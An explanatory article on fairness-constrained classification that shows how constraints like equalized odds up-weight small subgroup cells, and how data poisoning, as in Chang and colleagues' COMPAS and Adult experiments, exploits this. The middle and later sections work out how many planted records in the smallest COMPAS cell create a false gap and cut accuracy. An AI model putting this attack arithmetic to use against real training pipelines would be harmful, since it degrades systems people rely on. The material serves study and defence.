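# Why fair learners up-weight under-represented subgroups, and how data poisoning exploits it

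## What do fairness constraints ask of a classifier, and what can a data poisoner do?

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that aims to keep a classifier's decisions, or its mistakes, from falling more heavily on one group than on another. A classifier is a program that puts each case into one of two classes, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or default, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Developers train it by fitting it to past cases whose outcomes they know. Data poisoning is an attack on training in which someone adds or alters records to make the resulting classifier worse. Since about 2020, researchers have studied the two subjects together, because common ways of making a classifier fair also make it depend heavily on small subgroups in the data, and a few planted records can change a small subgroup a great deal.

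### Training for the lowest average error

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer has n past cases, each with features x (age, prior convictions, the current charge) and a label y, which is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and training picks, from some family of classifiers, the h with the lowest average loss:

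$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of past cases that the classifier gets wrong.

A standard test case comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of a commercial risk score called COMPAS. Its reporters took the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. The dataset is also called COMPAS, but the label researchers predict from it is whether the person was arrested again within two years, not the risk score. A positive label is therefore the unfavourable outcome for the defendant.

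Assessing fairness requires one more column of data, the protected attribute A, which records a trait, such as race or sex, that defines the groups to be treated equally. Removing A from the features does not ensure fairness, because other features can stand in for it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a zip code that correlates with race. A cell is the set of all training points that share one protected group and one label, so two groups and two labels make four cells.

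The table shows the cells in the two training sets used in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The paper's poisoning experiments are the main evidence on the subject. The second dataset, Adult, holds US census records. Its label is whether a person's income is above $50,000 a year, and its groups are men (the larger group) and women.

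| Cell | COMPAS share | COMPAS records (about) | Adult share | Adult records (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, negative | 28.5% | 602 | 48.5% | 7,460 |
| Larger group, positive | 31.8% | 671 | 16.5% | 2,540 |
| Smaller group, negative | 32.5% | 686 | 32.3% | 4,970 |
| Smaller group, positive | 7.2% | 152 | 2.6% | 400 |

The shares are averages over many random splits, and the counts are calculated from the average set sizes, 2,111 and 15,385. Chang and colleagues call the larger COMPAS group white, but they appear to have swapped the names. They count 3,175 records in that group before cleaning, which matches ProPublica's count of Black defendants, whereas ProPublica counted 2,103 white defendants. "Larger" and "smaller" are safer labels, and they are enough here because the arithmetic depends only on the sizes. The smallest COMPAS cell's share is less than half what it is in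 the raw records, because the training set leaves out the cases that a preliminary model fitted worst.

ERM takes no account of cells. Sorting the sum by cell shows what follows from that. If cell c holds $n_c$ points and the average loss within it is $L_c$, then

$$\text{average loss}=\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{n}\,L_c$$

Each cell counts, and pulls on the classifier during training, in proportion to its size. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model.

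Take a classifier that is right about every COMPAS record except those in the smallest cell, where it is always wrong. In other words, it predicts "no new arrest" for everybody in the smaller group. Its accuracy is 92.8%. On Adult the same kind of classifier, which never predicts a high income for a woman, would score about 97.4%. Now suppose that a rival classifier corrects half of the smallest COMPAS cell at the price of mistakes on 4.3% of the other records. The error rate in the cell drops from 100% to 50%, but the overall error rate goes up from 7.2% to 7.6%, and ERM keeps the original. (Where a single rule fits every cell well, no such choice comes up. The trouble starts when the features that predict the label differ from group to group.)

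In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) named this pattern "representation disparity", in which a model has a low average loss but a high loss for some group that makes up little of the data. Their example is speech recognisers, which do well overall but badly on minority accents. They also show that the disparity can grow, because people tend to leave a service that works poorly for them, and the next round of training data then includes fewer of them. In one of their simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and near-equal accuracy, and after 500 rounds of retraining almost nobody from one group was left.

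The size of the effect varies in practice. Wang and colleagues measured it on a very small cell: top-scoring answers by English learners on California's science test, which make up under 1% of all responses. They trained a language model to grade answers to five questions. On every question, the model widened the existing difference in top-score rates between English learners and other pupils by a modest 3.4% to 9.0% of that difference. Adding twenty genuine answers from the cell reduced the widening on four of the five questions, though only barely on one of them, and the results varied considerably between runs.

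### Rules for equal treatment

A fairness constraint adds a requirement to training beyond low average error. Researchers have proposed many such constraints, and most work on poisoning uses three of them. Each compares how often the classifier predicts "positive", written h(X) = 1, in the two groups.

Demographic parity asks that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P[h(X)=1\mid A=0]=P[h(X)=1\mid A=1]$$

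For a bank, this means approving the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not they would repay. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little training data on one of the groups. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the true rates of positive outcomes differ between groups. Given the COMPAS shares in the table, for example, a classifier that made no errors would predict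 "positive" for 53% of the larger group and 18% of the smaller.

Their own proposals take the true label into account. Equal opportunity asks for the same true positive rate in every group, that is, the same chance of a positive prediction among people whose label really is positive:

$$P[h(X)=1\mid A=0,Y=1]=P[h(X)=1\mid A=1,Y=1]$$

Among applicants who would repay, each group then has the same chance of a loan. Equalized odds asks for this and also for the same false positive rate, the rate of positive predictions among people whose label is negative:

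$$P[h(X)=1\mid A=0,Y=y]=P[h(X)=1\mid A=1,Y=y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A perfect classifier satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues had in mind a positive label that is good for the person, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. On COMPAS the positive label is bad for the person, so equal opportunity applied literally would equalise how often the classifier correctly flags people who go on to be arrested. Equalized odds, which Chang and colleagues impose, avoids this problem because it covers both labels.

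Few classifiers meet any of these equations exactly. The fairness gap Δ measures how far off a classifier is: it is the largest difference between groups in the rate that the chosen rule equalises. For equalized odds,

$$\Delta(h)=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big|P[h(X)=1\mid A=0,Y=y]-P[h(X)=1\mid A=1,Y=y]\big|$$

The classifier that misclassifies everyone in the smallest COMPAS cell is 92.8% accurate, but its true positive rate is 1 in the larger group and 0 in the smaller, so Δ = 1, the worst possible value. The commercial COMPAS score is a less extreme case. ProPublica found that its predictions of reoffending came true about equally often for Black and white defendants (63% and 59%). But among people who did not reoffend, the score marked 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it marked 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white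 defendants as low risk. The score's equalized-odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.21.

A fair learner is a training method that minimises loss subject to a limit on this gap:

$$\min_h\ \text{average loss}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(h)\le\delta$$

The tolerance δ is the largest gap that the learner allows, and δ = 0 means exact equality. Chang and colleagues compare learners with δ at 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The definition varies across the field. Agarwal and colleagues apply the tolerance to the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ from each other by up to twice the stated amount. Under equalized odds, every rate in the constraint is an average within one cell, however few people the cell holds, so a limit on Δ acts like extra weight on the points in small cells.

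The learner can check Δ only on its training data. The limit on Δ should also hold for new people if the training data resemble them. But if somebody has planted records in the data, the learner equalises rates computed partly from those records.

### What a data poisoner can do

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) also includes removing samples. Attacks differ in what the adversary knows, can change, and wants to achieve.

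NIST classifies attackers by what they know, using terms from computer security. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The attacker in Chang and colleagues is close to white-box because it sees the clean training data and knows the task, the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. Few real attackers would know that much, so such experiments are best read as tests of the worst case. However, *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes an attack on groups' equal treatment that can work with less knowledge, since it succeeded even when the attacker designed the poison against a substitute for the real model.

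Adversarial sampling gives the attacker the least control over the data. The attacker can only choose which records from a pool of genuine, correctly labelled ones enter the training set. Chang and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case for something like lending, where an insider may be unable to forge an application but could help decide which applications the bank keeps as training data. Adversarial labelling also lets the attacker flip labels, as a corrupt or prejudiced loan officer might. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who can also change the features. In what security researchers call "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker has no control over labels but may still alter features. Adversarial sampling is narrower because every planted record is true, so checking records one at a time would find nothing false.

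An attacker may want to lower accuracy, as in Chang and colleagues, where the attacker looks for the records that will give the finished fair classifier the highest loss on ordinary people. NIST classes this as an availability attack, one that degrades the model on all inputs until it is of little use. Or the attacker may want to make the model less fair. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack designed to widen gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds with little loss of overall accuracy, and it does not need a model with usable gradients. NIST notes that routine monitoring usually reveals availability attacks, because measures such as accuracy fall sharply. An attack that changed only the fairness gap would pass that kind of monitoring unless somebody also tracked error rates by group. A single attack may also leave a fair learner both less accurate and less fair.

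The literature measures the size of an attack in two ways. Experimental papers mostly report the contamination ratio ε, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. With n clean records, the attacker adds εn poisoned ones.

Theory papers tend to use the malicious noise rate α, the fraction of the whole training set that the adversary controls. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) define a model in which each point in a clean sample is marked independently with probability α. The adversary can replace the marked points with arbitrary ones, changing their features, labels and even protected groups. It knows the learning method, the true distribution and the entire clean sample, and it has unlimited computing power, but it cannot choose which points are marked.

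Converting between the two is simple:

$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

So ε = 0.10 corresponds to an α of about 0.09, and ε = 0.20 to about 0.17. Chang and colleagues at one point describe ε = 0.1 as control of 10% of the training data, which is slightly too high. The conversion matches only the share of corrupted data. Malicious noise destroys the clean points it replaces, while an attacker who adds records leaves all the clean ones in place. The malicious adversary can also invent points that no sampling attacker could find.

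On the cleaned COMPAS data, ε = 0.10 comes to about 211 planted records among 2,322. The smallest cell has 152 people in it.

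## Why does a fairness constraint turn into weights on training points?

A fairness constraint applies to rates rather than individual training records, but a learner that obeys it ends up giving some records more weight than others. The "reductions approach" of Agarwal and colleagues shows this most clearly, because it converts the constraint into an explicit weight on every training point. Chang and colleagues used this method to train two of the three kinds of fair classifier they attacked. The third kind applies a correction after training.

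### From a limit on rates to a price on violations

Let R(a,y) be the share of cell (a,y) for which a classifier h predicts "positive", and R(y) the same share among everyone with label y. For y = 1 these are true positive rates, and for y = 0 they are false positive rates. The learner has to solve

$$\min_h\ \text{err}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |R(a,y)-R(y)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } a \text{ and } y$$

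where err(h) is the error rate on the training data. With two groups there are four cells, and each cell's rate can be too high or too low, so equalized odds amounts to eight constraints.

Ordinary training software cannot handle constraints like these, because it only knows how to minimise a sum of losses over training points. The usual remedy in optimisation is a Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective and charges for breaking them. Each constraint has a multiplier, a price of zero or more per unit of violation. Subtracting a cell's "too low" price from its "too high" price leaves one signed multiplier λ(a,y) per cell. It is positive if the classifier predicts "positive" too often in that cell and negative if it does so too seldom. The objective becomes

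$$L(h,\lambda)=\text{err}(h)+\sum_{a,y}\lambda(a,y)\,\big[R(a,y)-R(y)\big]-\delta\sum_k\lambda_k$$

where the last sum runs over the eight separate prices.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game between two players. One chooses the classifier and tries to make L small, and the other chooses the prices and tries to make L large. If the classifier breaks a constraint, the second player can push L up without limit by raising that constraint's price, so such a classifier cannot be the answer. If the classifier obeys every constraint, no choice of prices can raise L above its error rate. At the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice, the classifier is therefore the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints. (Strictly, it is a random mixture of classifiers. Allowing mixtures guarantees that an equilibrium exists and can give a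 better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.)

### Where the size of the cell comes in

Once the prices are fixed, the first player has an ordinary minimisation to do, but its terms are on different scales. The error rate is an average over all n training points, whereas R(a,y) is an average over only the n(a,y) points in one cell. Writing p(a,y) = n(a,y)/n for the cell's share of the data puts both on the same scale:

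$$R(a,y)=\frac{1}{n(a,y)}\sum_{i\in(a,y)}h(x_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in(a,y)}\frac{h(x_i)}{p(a,y)}$$

The division by p(a,y) comes only from this step, and it reflects how much one prediction changes a rate. In the COMPAS training data, the smaller group has about 152 positives, so changing the prediction for one of them changes that group's true positive rate by 1/152, or 0.66 percentage points. The larger group has 671 positives, so one prediction changes its rate by only 0.15 points. A fixed penalty per unit of rate is therefore larger per person in the smaller cell.

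Doing the same for R(y) and collecting terms gives a single sum over training points, in which each point has one cost for the prediction 0 and another for the prediction 1:

$$C_i^0=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\neq0\},\qquad C_i^1=\mathbf 1\{Y_i\neq1\}+\frac{\lambda(A_i,Y_i)}{p(A_i,Y_i)}-\sum_{a}\frac{\lambda(a,Y_i)}{p(Y_i)}$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and p(y) is the share of the data with label y. If every multiplier is zero, the cost is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which is plain ERM. Otherwise, the last two terms change the cost of predicting "positive". Together they make up the cost adjustment d(a,y), which is the same for every point in a cell.

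The final step turns costs into weights. Training depends only on which of a point's two predictions has the lower cost, and by how much. So each point is given the lower-cost prediction as its training label and the difference in costs, $|C_i^0-C_i^1|$, as its weight. For a point whose true label is positive, the costs are 1 and d, so the weight is |1 − d|. For a true negative, they are 0 and 1 + d, so the weight is |1 + d|. Any learning program that accepts weighted examples can then train on these points without knowing the protected attribute or the fairness rule.

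### The balance between two cells

With two groups a and a′, the formula for d has a useful consequence. Separately for each label,

$$p(a,y)\,d(a,y)+p(a',y)\,d(a',y)=0$$

A classifier that predicts "positive" for everybody has no fairness gap, so the adjustments it incurs must cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues use this identity to save computing time, since it leaves only one number per label to search over. The identity also makes the adjustments to a large cell and a small one inversely proportional to their sizes.

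The positives in COMPAS make up 31.8% of the training data in the larger group and 7.2% in the smaller. Suppose the multipliers add 0.10 to the cost of predicting "positive" in the larger cell. The adjustment in the smaller cell must then be

$$d=-\frac{0.318\times0.10}{0.072}\approx-0.44$$

Each positive in the larger group now has weight 0.90, and each positive in the smaller group has weight 1.44. The 671 people in the larger cell therefore count as about 604, and the 152 in the smaller cell count as about 219, so the total is still 823. As long as no adjustment is larger than 1 in size, the constraint moves weight between cells with the same label without changing their total.

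The ratio between the two cells' sizes matters more than their absolute sizes. On Adult, where positive men are 16.5% of the data and positive women 2.6%, the same +0.10 for men forces −0.63 for women, and a high-earning woman's record has weight 1.63. Among the negatives in COMPAS, the smaller group's cell is slightly the bigger of the two, so +0.10 for the larger group means only −0.09 for the smaller. Belonging to a minority therefore does not by itself give a record a large adjustment; its cell must also be much smaller than its counterpart.

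### When the small cell loses weight

Whether a fairness constraint raises or lowers a point's weight depends on which cell the classifier is treating worse, not on the cell's size. Chang and colleagues explain their attack by saying that fair models give more weight to points from under-represented parts of the data, and short accounts of the subject tend to say the same. This is true only when the classifier is treating those parts worse.

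If the smaller group has the lower true positive rate, the classifier predicts "positive" too rarely for that group. Its multiplier is negative, so d is negative and the weight 1 − d is above 1. If the smaller group has the higher true positive rate, the multiplier and d are positive, so the weight is below 1. The same arithmetic on COMPAS gives the following.

| Situation among COMPAS positives | Larger cell: d | Larger cell: weight | Smaller cell: d | Smaller cell: weight |
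|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cell has the lower true positive rate | +0.10 | 0.90 | −0.44 | 1.44 |
| Smaller cell has the higher true positive rate | −0.10 | 1.10 | +0.44 | 0.56 |
| The same, with multipliers four times as large | −0.40 | 1.40 | +1.77 | 0.77, as a *negative* |

In the last row, d has passed 1, so predicting "positive" for a true positive is penalized more than predicting "negative", and the method trains on these people with the wrong label. It does so because it can close a gap with only a few errors in a small cell. Lowering the small cell's true positive rate by one percentage point takes about 1.5 extra mistakes, while raising the larger cell's rate by a point means correcting 6.7. The small cell's labels flip as soon as the larger cell's adjustment goes below about −0.23. The larger cell's own labels would flip only if its adjustment exceeded 1, and by then each record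 in the small cell would have weight 5.4.

The method flips labels deliberately. The *Reductions* user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that implements the method, describes "signed weights" that relabel samples as well as reweighting them. The absolute value of a signed weight is the sample's weight, and its sign gives the label.

The rule is mirrored for negatives, where a cell with too high a false positive rate has a positive multiplier and its weight, 1 + d, goes up. Under equalized odds, with moderate multipliers, the cell with the higher error rate therefore gains weight and its counterpart with the same label loses it. Small cells always get the larger adjustment, but not always the larger weight. They usually gain weight because ERM tends to have higher error rates on small cells, but whether they do has to be checked for each dataset and can change during training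 as the classifier changes.

The multipliers settle wherever the rates come within the tolerance, which need not give the two cells equal total weight. For the two COMPAS cells of positives to count the same in total, each record in the smaller one would need a weight of 2.7, but the weight the method reaches may be much smaller than that, or larger.

Demographic parity compares whole groups regardless of label, so its adjustment depends only on the group and shifts the weights of positives and negatives in opposite directions. On COMPAS, an adjustment of +0.10 for the larger group (60.3% of the data) requires −0.15 for the smaller (39.7%). This raises the weight of the smaller group's positives to 1.15 and lowers that of its negatives to 0.85.

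### The same division without the algorithm

One might suspect that the division by cell size is a quirk of one training method. It also appears when researchers derive the best possible fair classifier directly, with no training at all. Suppose the true probability P that a person is positive were known, given the person's features and group. Under equal opportunity only the positives have a cost adjustment, so predicting "positive" has an expected cost of Pd + (1 − P) and predicting "negative" an expected cost of P. The cheaper choice is "positive" whenever

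$$P\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2-d}$$

When d = 0, the threshold is the usual one half. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves a formula of this form in which d is a multiplier divided by the cell's share of the population. With the COMPAS adjustments of +0.10 and −0.44, the threshold would be 0.53 for the larger group and 0.41 for the smaller.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) uses a classical theorem on hypothesis testing to show that demographic parity moves each group's threshold away from one half by t/(2p), where p is the group's share and t is the same number for both groups. This agrees exactly with the cost formula, which puts the threshold at (1 + d)/2. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban,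 2024) covers more fairness rules, including equalized odds, and shows that changing the costs, resampling the cells and adjusting a finished classifier's thresholds can all lead to the same optimum.

These results apply to an ideal case in which the probabilities are known exactly and the classifier can see each person's group. A real learner has to find both the classifier and the multipliers from the training data.

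### How the algorithm finds the multipliers

Agarwal and colleagues find them by repeated retraining. Each of the eight constraints has a running score θ, which starts at zero. In every round the algorithm converts the scores into prices,

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

computes the weights those prices imply, trains a classifier on the weighted data, and measures how far that classifier breaks each constraint. It then adds a small multiple of each violation to the matching score. A broken constraint therefore becomes more expensive in the next round, and one that the classifier satisfies with room to spare becomes cheaper. Because the prices depend exponentially on the scores, this procedure goes by the name of exponentiated gradient.

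In the first round all eight penalties are equal, so each cell's "too high" and "too low" penalties cancel out and the first classifier is trained by plain ERM. Suppose that on COMPAS this produces the classifier from the previous section, which is wrong about every positive in the smaller group and right about everyone else. The true positive rate over both groups is then about 0.82. The smaller cell, at 0, is 0.82 below that rate, and the larger cell, at 1, is 0.18 above it. The overall rate is always closer to the larger cell's rate because that cell contributes most of the people. The penalty for under-predicting in the smaller cell therefore rises fastest, and the second classifier trains on data in which those 152 people have more weight.

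The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount. Its output is the collection of classifiers from all the rounds, and each prediction comes from one picked at random. According to Fairlearn's documentation, predicting twice for the same person may therefore give two different answers.

The constant B caps the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalties for violating the constraints. Agarwal and colleagues need this cap to prove that the loop converges, but it also limits how strictly the learner can enforce the constraints. At the cap, a violation of size v adds a penalty of Bv. Breaking a constraint can reduce the error rate by at most 1, so violations of up to roughly 1/B beyond the tolerance may remain on the training data. To guarantee that this excess is no more than about 0.01, B has to be about 100.

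Second, B limits the weights. If the entire budget went to the small COMPAS cell, the adjustment there would be about 11.3 × B. With B = 100, a single person's record could in principle weigh over 1,100 times as much as in ordinary training. The multipliers would normally stay far below their cap, B, because they stop rising once the classifier meets the constraints. But they rise further when closing the gap reduces accuracy more, and the cap is their only fixed limit. Since Fairlearn 0.5.0, the parameter *eps* (default 0.01) has only determined this cap, although it looks like a tolerance. Users set the tolerance as part of the constraint.

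It is less certain how close real runs come to the equilibrium. For equalized odds with B = 100 and a precision of 0.01, the convergence theorem gives a bound of about 3.5 billion rounds, while Fairlearn stops after 50 by default. That bound covers the worst case, and the method did well in its developers' own tests on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 records. It matched or beat the older methods in the comparison, and in most cases it removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was a Dutch census dataset, where the error rate rose the most in relative terms.

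### Small cells have the least reliable rates

The learner adjusts its weights in response to rates measured on the training data, and a rate measured on few people is noisy. If the true positive rate is really 80%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 3.2 percentage points in a sample of 152 people and about 1.5 in a sample of 671. In the small COMPAS cell, changing two predictions can move the rate by more than 0.01, one of the tolerances that Chang and colleagues use.

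Agarwal and colleagues prove guarantees that follow the same pattern. The classifier's error rate on new people exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks, for most kinds of classifier, like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the size of the whole dataset. The fairness gap on new people shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n(a,y)}$, with a separate bound for each cell. Adding ten thousand records from the larger group would improve the first guarantee but barely change the smaller group's part of the second.

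Agarwal and colleagues' theory allows for this by giving small cells a looser tolerance. Their experiments, however, applied the same tolerance to every constraint, and Fairlearn's constraints also take a single bound for all groups. A learner set up this way holds the noisiest rate in the data to the same standard as the most reliable one, and responds to any apparent violation in the noisiest rate with the largest adjustment per person. This is a weakness even if nobody tampers with the data, because some of the gap being corrected is sampling error.

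### What the weighting is for

Extra weight on a small cell is the right correction if the cell is small because people are missing from it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a strong version of this claim: under certain conditions, ERM with an equal-opportunity constraint, trained on biased data, returns the classifier that is most accurate on the *unbiased* population. In that case the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy, and it prevents harm that the bias would have done.

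The model has an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has its own best classifier. Both classifiers predict "positive" for the same share of their group, and in both groups a person's true label differs from the prediction at random with the same probability η. Bias then affects the disadvantaged group's training data in two ways. Positives enter the data with probability β₊ and negatives with probability β₋, so either may be under-represented. Each remaining positive is then mislabeled as negative with probability ν, as when a prejudiced manager rates good applicants as poor.

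Blum and Stangl illustrate the case where η = 1/3, β₊ = 1/3 and there is no other bias. If the disadvantaged group has 180 people and the best classifier would accept 90 of them, 60 of those 90 are truly positive and 30 are negative. Two-thirds of the positives then go missing, which leaves 20 positives and 30 negatives, so ERM makes fewer mistakes by rejecting them all. Negatives were already the majority among the other 90 people, so ERM rejects the entire group.

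Equal opportunity makes it too inaccurate to reject the whole disadvantaged group. The true positive rate there would be zero, so the constraint would require a rate of zero in the advantaged group as well, where it would cause many errors. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. It accepted 60 of the disadvantaged group's 90 positives before the bias and accepts 20 of the remaining 30 after it, which is two-thirds both times.

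Suppose the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population. For the learner to accept the 90 people in this group whom the best classifier accepts, the group's positives need a weight above 1.5, so that the 20 positives remaining among them outweigh the 30 negatives. The weight must also stay below 6, or the learner would start accepting the other 90, where 10 positives remain against 60 negatives. In the biased data, the advantaged group has nine times as many positives as the disadvantaged group. By the balance identity, an adjustment of +0.10 on the advantaged side becomes −0.90 on the other, which gives the disadvantaged positives a weight of 1.90, within the required range. The advantaged group's weight of 0.90 is too close to 1 to change any of its decisions. The learner therefore recovers the best classifier for both groups without any information that people are missing from the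 data.

The general result requires two inequalities:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

If the first inequality fails, the learner does best on the biased data by rejecting everyone in both groups, and if the second fails, by accepting everyone. Both are easier to meet when the labels are less noisy and the advantaged group is larger. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population, both hold for every η below 1/3, however severe the bias (short of removing or mislabelling everybody). In the example above, recovery works until the disadvantaged group exceeds three-quarters of the population. Sharma and Deshpande show that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the sufficiency result to label noise that varies from person to person but stays below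 a fixed limit.

The other assumptions are more restrictive. The proof assumes unlimited training data, so it does not deal with the sampling error in a cell of 152 people. It also assumes that the learner can use a separate classifier for each group and that the two groups have equal true rates of positive labels. The recorded rates in the cleaned COMPAS data are 53% and 18%, but the true rates could still be equal. Blum and Stangl cite crimes that different groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest them at very different rates. In such a case, the gap in recorded rates would reflect bias in the data, but the training data alone cannot show whether this is true of COMPAS.

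The result also depends on the fairness rule. Equalized odds, the rule in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, recovers the best classifier when positives are missing but fails when they are mislabelled. The best classifier accepts the mislabelled people, who count as false positives in the data, so its false positive rates are unequal and the constraint excludes it. Demographic parity fails even in the simplest case. If labels are perfectly predictable, half of each group is positive, and half of the disadvantaged positives are missing, the best classifier accepts one-third of the disadvantaged people in the data and half of the advantaged ones, which violates the requirement of equal acceptance rates.

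These recovery results all assume that the bias affects records at random within a cell. An attacker instead selects records by their features, which Chang and colleagues give as one reason the proof offers no protection against poisoning. If the best classifier misclassifies the records added to a small cell, its true positive rate on the training data falls in that group alone. It then no longer satisfies the constraint, so a learner that requires exact equality has to reject it.

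## How much influence does a poisoned point gain in a small cell?

An attacker can make a classifier look unfair on its training data with few records by putting them all in a small cell. The number needed depends only on the cell sizes, so we can calculate it before considering any attack algorithm. Apart from the measurements credited to Chang and colleagues, the numbers are illustrative calculations from the average cell sizes in their COMPAS data.

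### What 211 records do to a rate

At ε = 0.10, an attacker adds 211 records, which make up only 9% of the enlarged training set. But if all of them are added to the cell containing the smaller group's 152 positives, that cell grows to 363 records, 58% of which are poisoned.

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of the honest positives right in both groups and gets every planted record wrong. The true positive rate that the learner measures in the small cell is then

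$$\frac{0.95\times152+0\times211}{363}\approx0.40$$

The larger group's rate is still 0.95, so the gap measured on the training data is 0.55. This gap is false because the classifier still treats honest people in the two groups alike.

A record that the classifier gets wrong can be genuine. Police rearrest some people with few prior convictions, but a classifier trained on typical cases will predict that these people won't be rearrested. Chang and colleagues left such hard cases out of the clean data and put them in the pool from which the attacker draws. Judging by the shares they report, the pool holds about 630 positives from the smaller group. About 590 of these are hard cases, nearly three times as many as the attacker needs.

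In their experiment, at ε = 0.10, an unconstrained model had a fairness gap of 0.54 on the poisoned training data, close to the calculated 0.55. The gap was 0.30 when the added records were random draws from the same pool, which also do some harm because about 50 of the 211 would land in the small cell. The close match between 0.54 and 0.55 is partly luck. Without any poison, the unconstrained model already had a gap of 0.21 on test data, so the two groups did not start out equal, and not quite all of the attacker's records went into the smallest cell. If the clean gap was in the true positive rate, these two departures from the simple calculation have opposite effects on the gap.

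The cleaning step also made the cell easier to poison by reducing its share of the COMPAS data from about 16% to 7.2%. At the original 16%, the poisoned points from an attack with ε = 0.10 would make up 39% of the cell and lower its measured rate to about 0.58.

Even a learner that tolerates a gap of 0.1 has to react long before the attacker reaches 211 records, because 18 misclassified records in the small cell are enough to push the gap above 0.1. In the larger group's positive cell, it would take 79.

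### Why plain ERM can ignore the same records

For ERM, misclassifying all 211 planted records adds about 9 percentage points to the training error, whichever cell they are in. To get them right, the classifier would have to predict "positive" for everyone who resembles them, and most of those people are negatives.

As a crude model, suppose the planted records look exactly like the smaller group's 686 negatives. Predicting "positive" for all of them would correct 211 mistakes and create 686 new ones, so ERM leaves the planted records misclassified. Chang and colleagues found much the same in the experiment, where the unconstrained models' accuracy on the poison stayed close to zero. An attack designed against ERM can still reduce its accuracy somewhat, but ERM does not penalize a gap between groups, whereas a fairness constraint with a tolerance of 0.01 rules out a gap of 0.55.

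### Two ways to close a false gap

The fair learner can fit the planted records. To bring the small cell's measured rate back to 0.95, it would have to classify about 200 of the 211 records correctly, which would cause false positives among honest people whose records resemble the planted ones.

Or it can do worse on the larger group. Lowering that group's true positive rate from 0.95 to 0.40 means misclassifying about 370 more of its 671 positives. The cell holds 31.8% of the clean data, so the loss of overall accuracy is

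$$0.55\times31.8\%\approx17.5\text{ percentage points}$$

which is in the range of the losses that Chang and colleagues measured for their two strictest learners. A tolerance of 0.1 would let the learner stop a little earlier, at a loss of about 14 points. In either case the training data look fair afterwards while a real gap has opened, because honest positives in the smaller group still have a rate of 0.95.

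Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, describe the same choice when an adversary has raised a rate. If corrupted records raise one group's true positive rate from 95% to 100%, the learner has to find those records to bring it back down, which they compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. It may be easier to raise the other groups' rates to 100% as well.

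Which of the two loses less accuracy depends on the training method. The exact-fairness method of Hardt and colleagues takes a trained classifier and randomly changes some of its predictions, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and the original prediction, so it cannot single out the planted records. To raise the small cell's rate to 0.95, it would have to turn about 92% of the smaller group's negative predictions into positive ones. If the classifier was also right about 95% of the genuine negatives, this would correct the predictions for about 200 planted records and create about 600 false positives. The smaller group's false positive rate would rise to 0.92, violating the other requirement of equalized odds, that false positive rates be equal across groups. Lowering the larger group's rate adds 370 mistakes and hardly changes its false positive rate. This is consistent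 with the experiment, in which the method left accuracy on the COMPAS poison about the same as the unconstrained model's, while accuracy on the clean data fell sharply.

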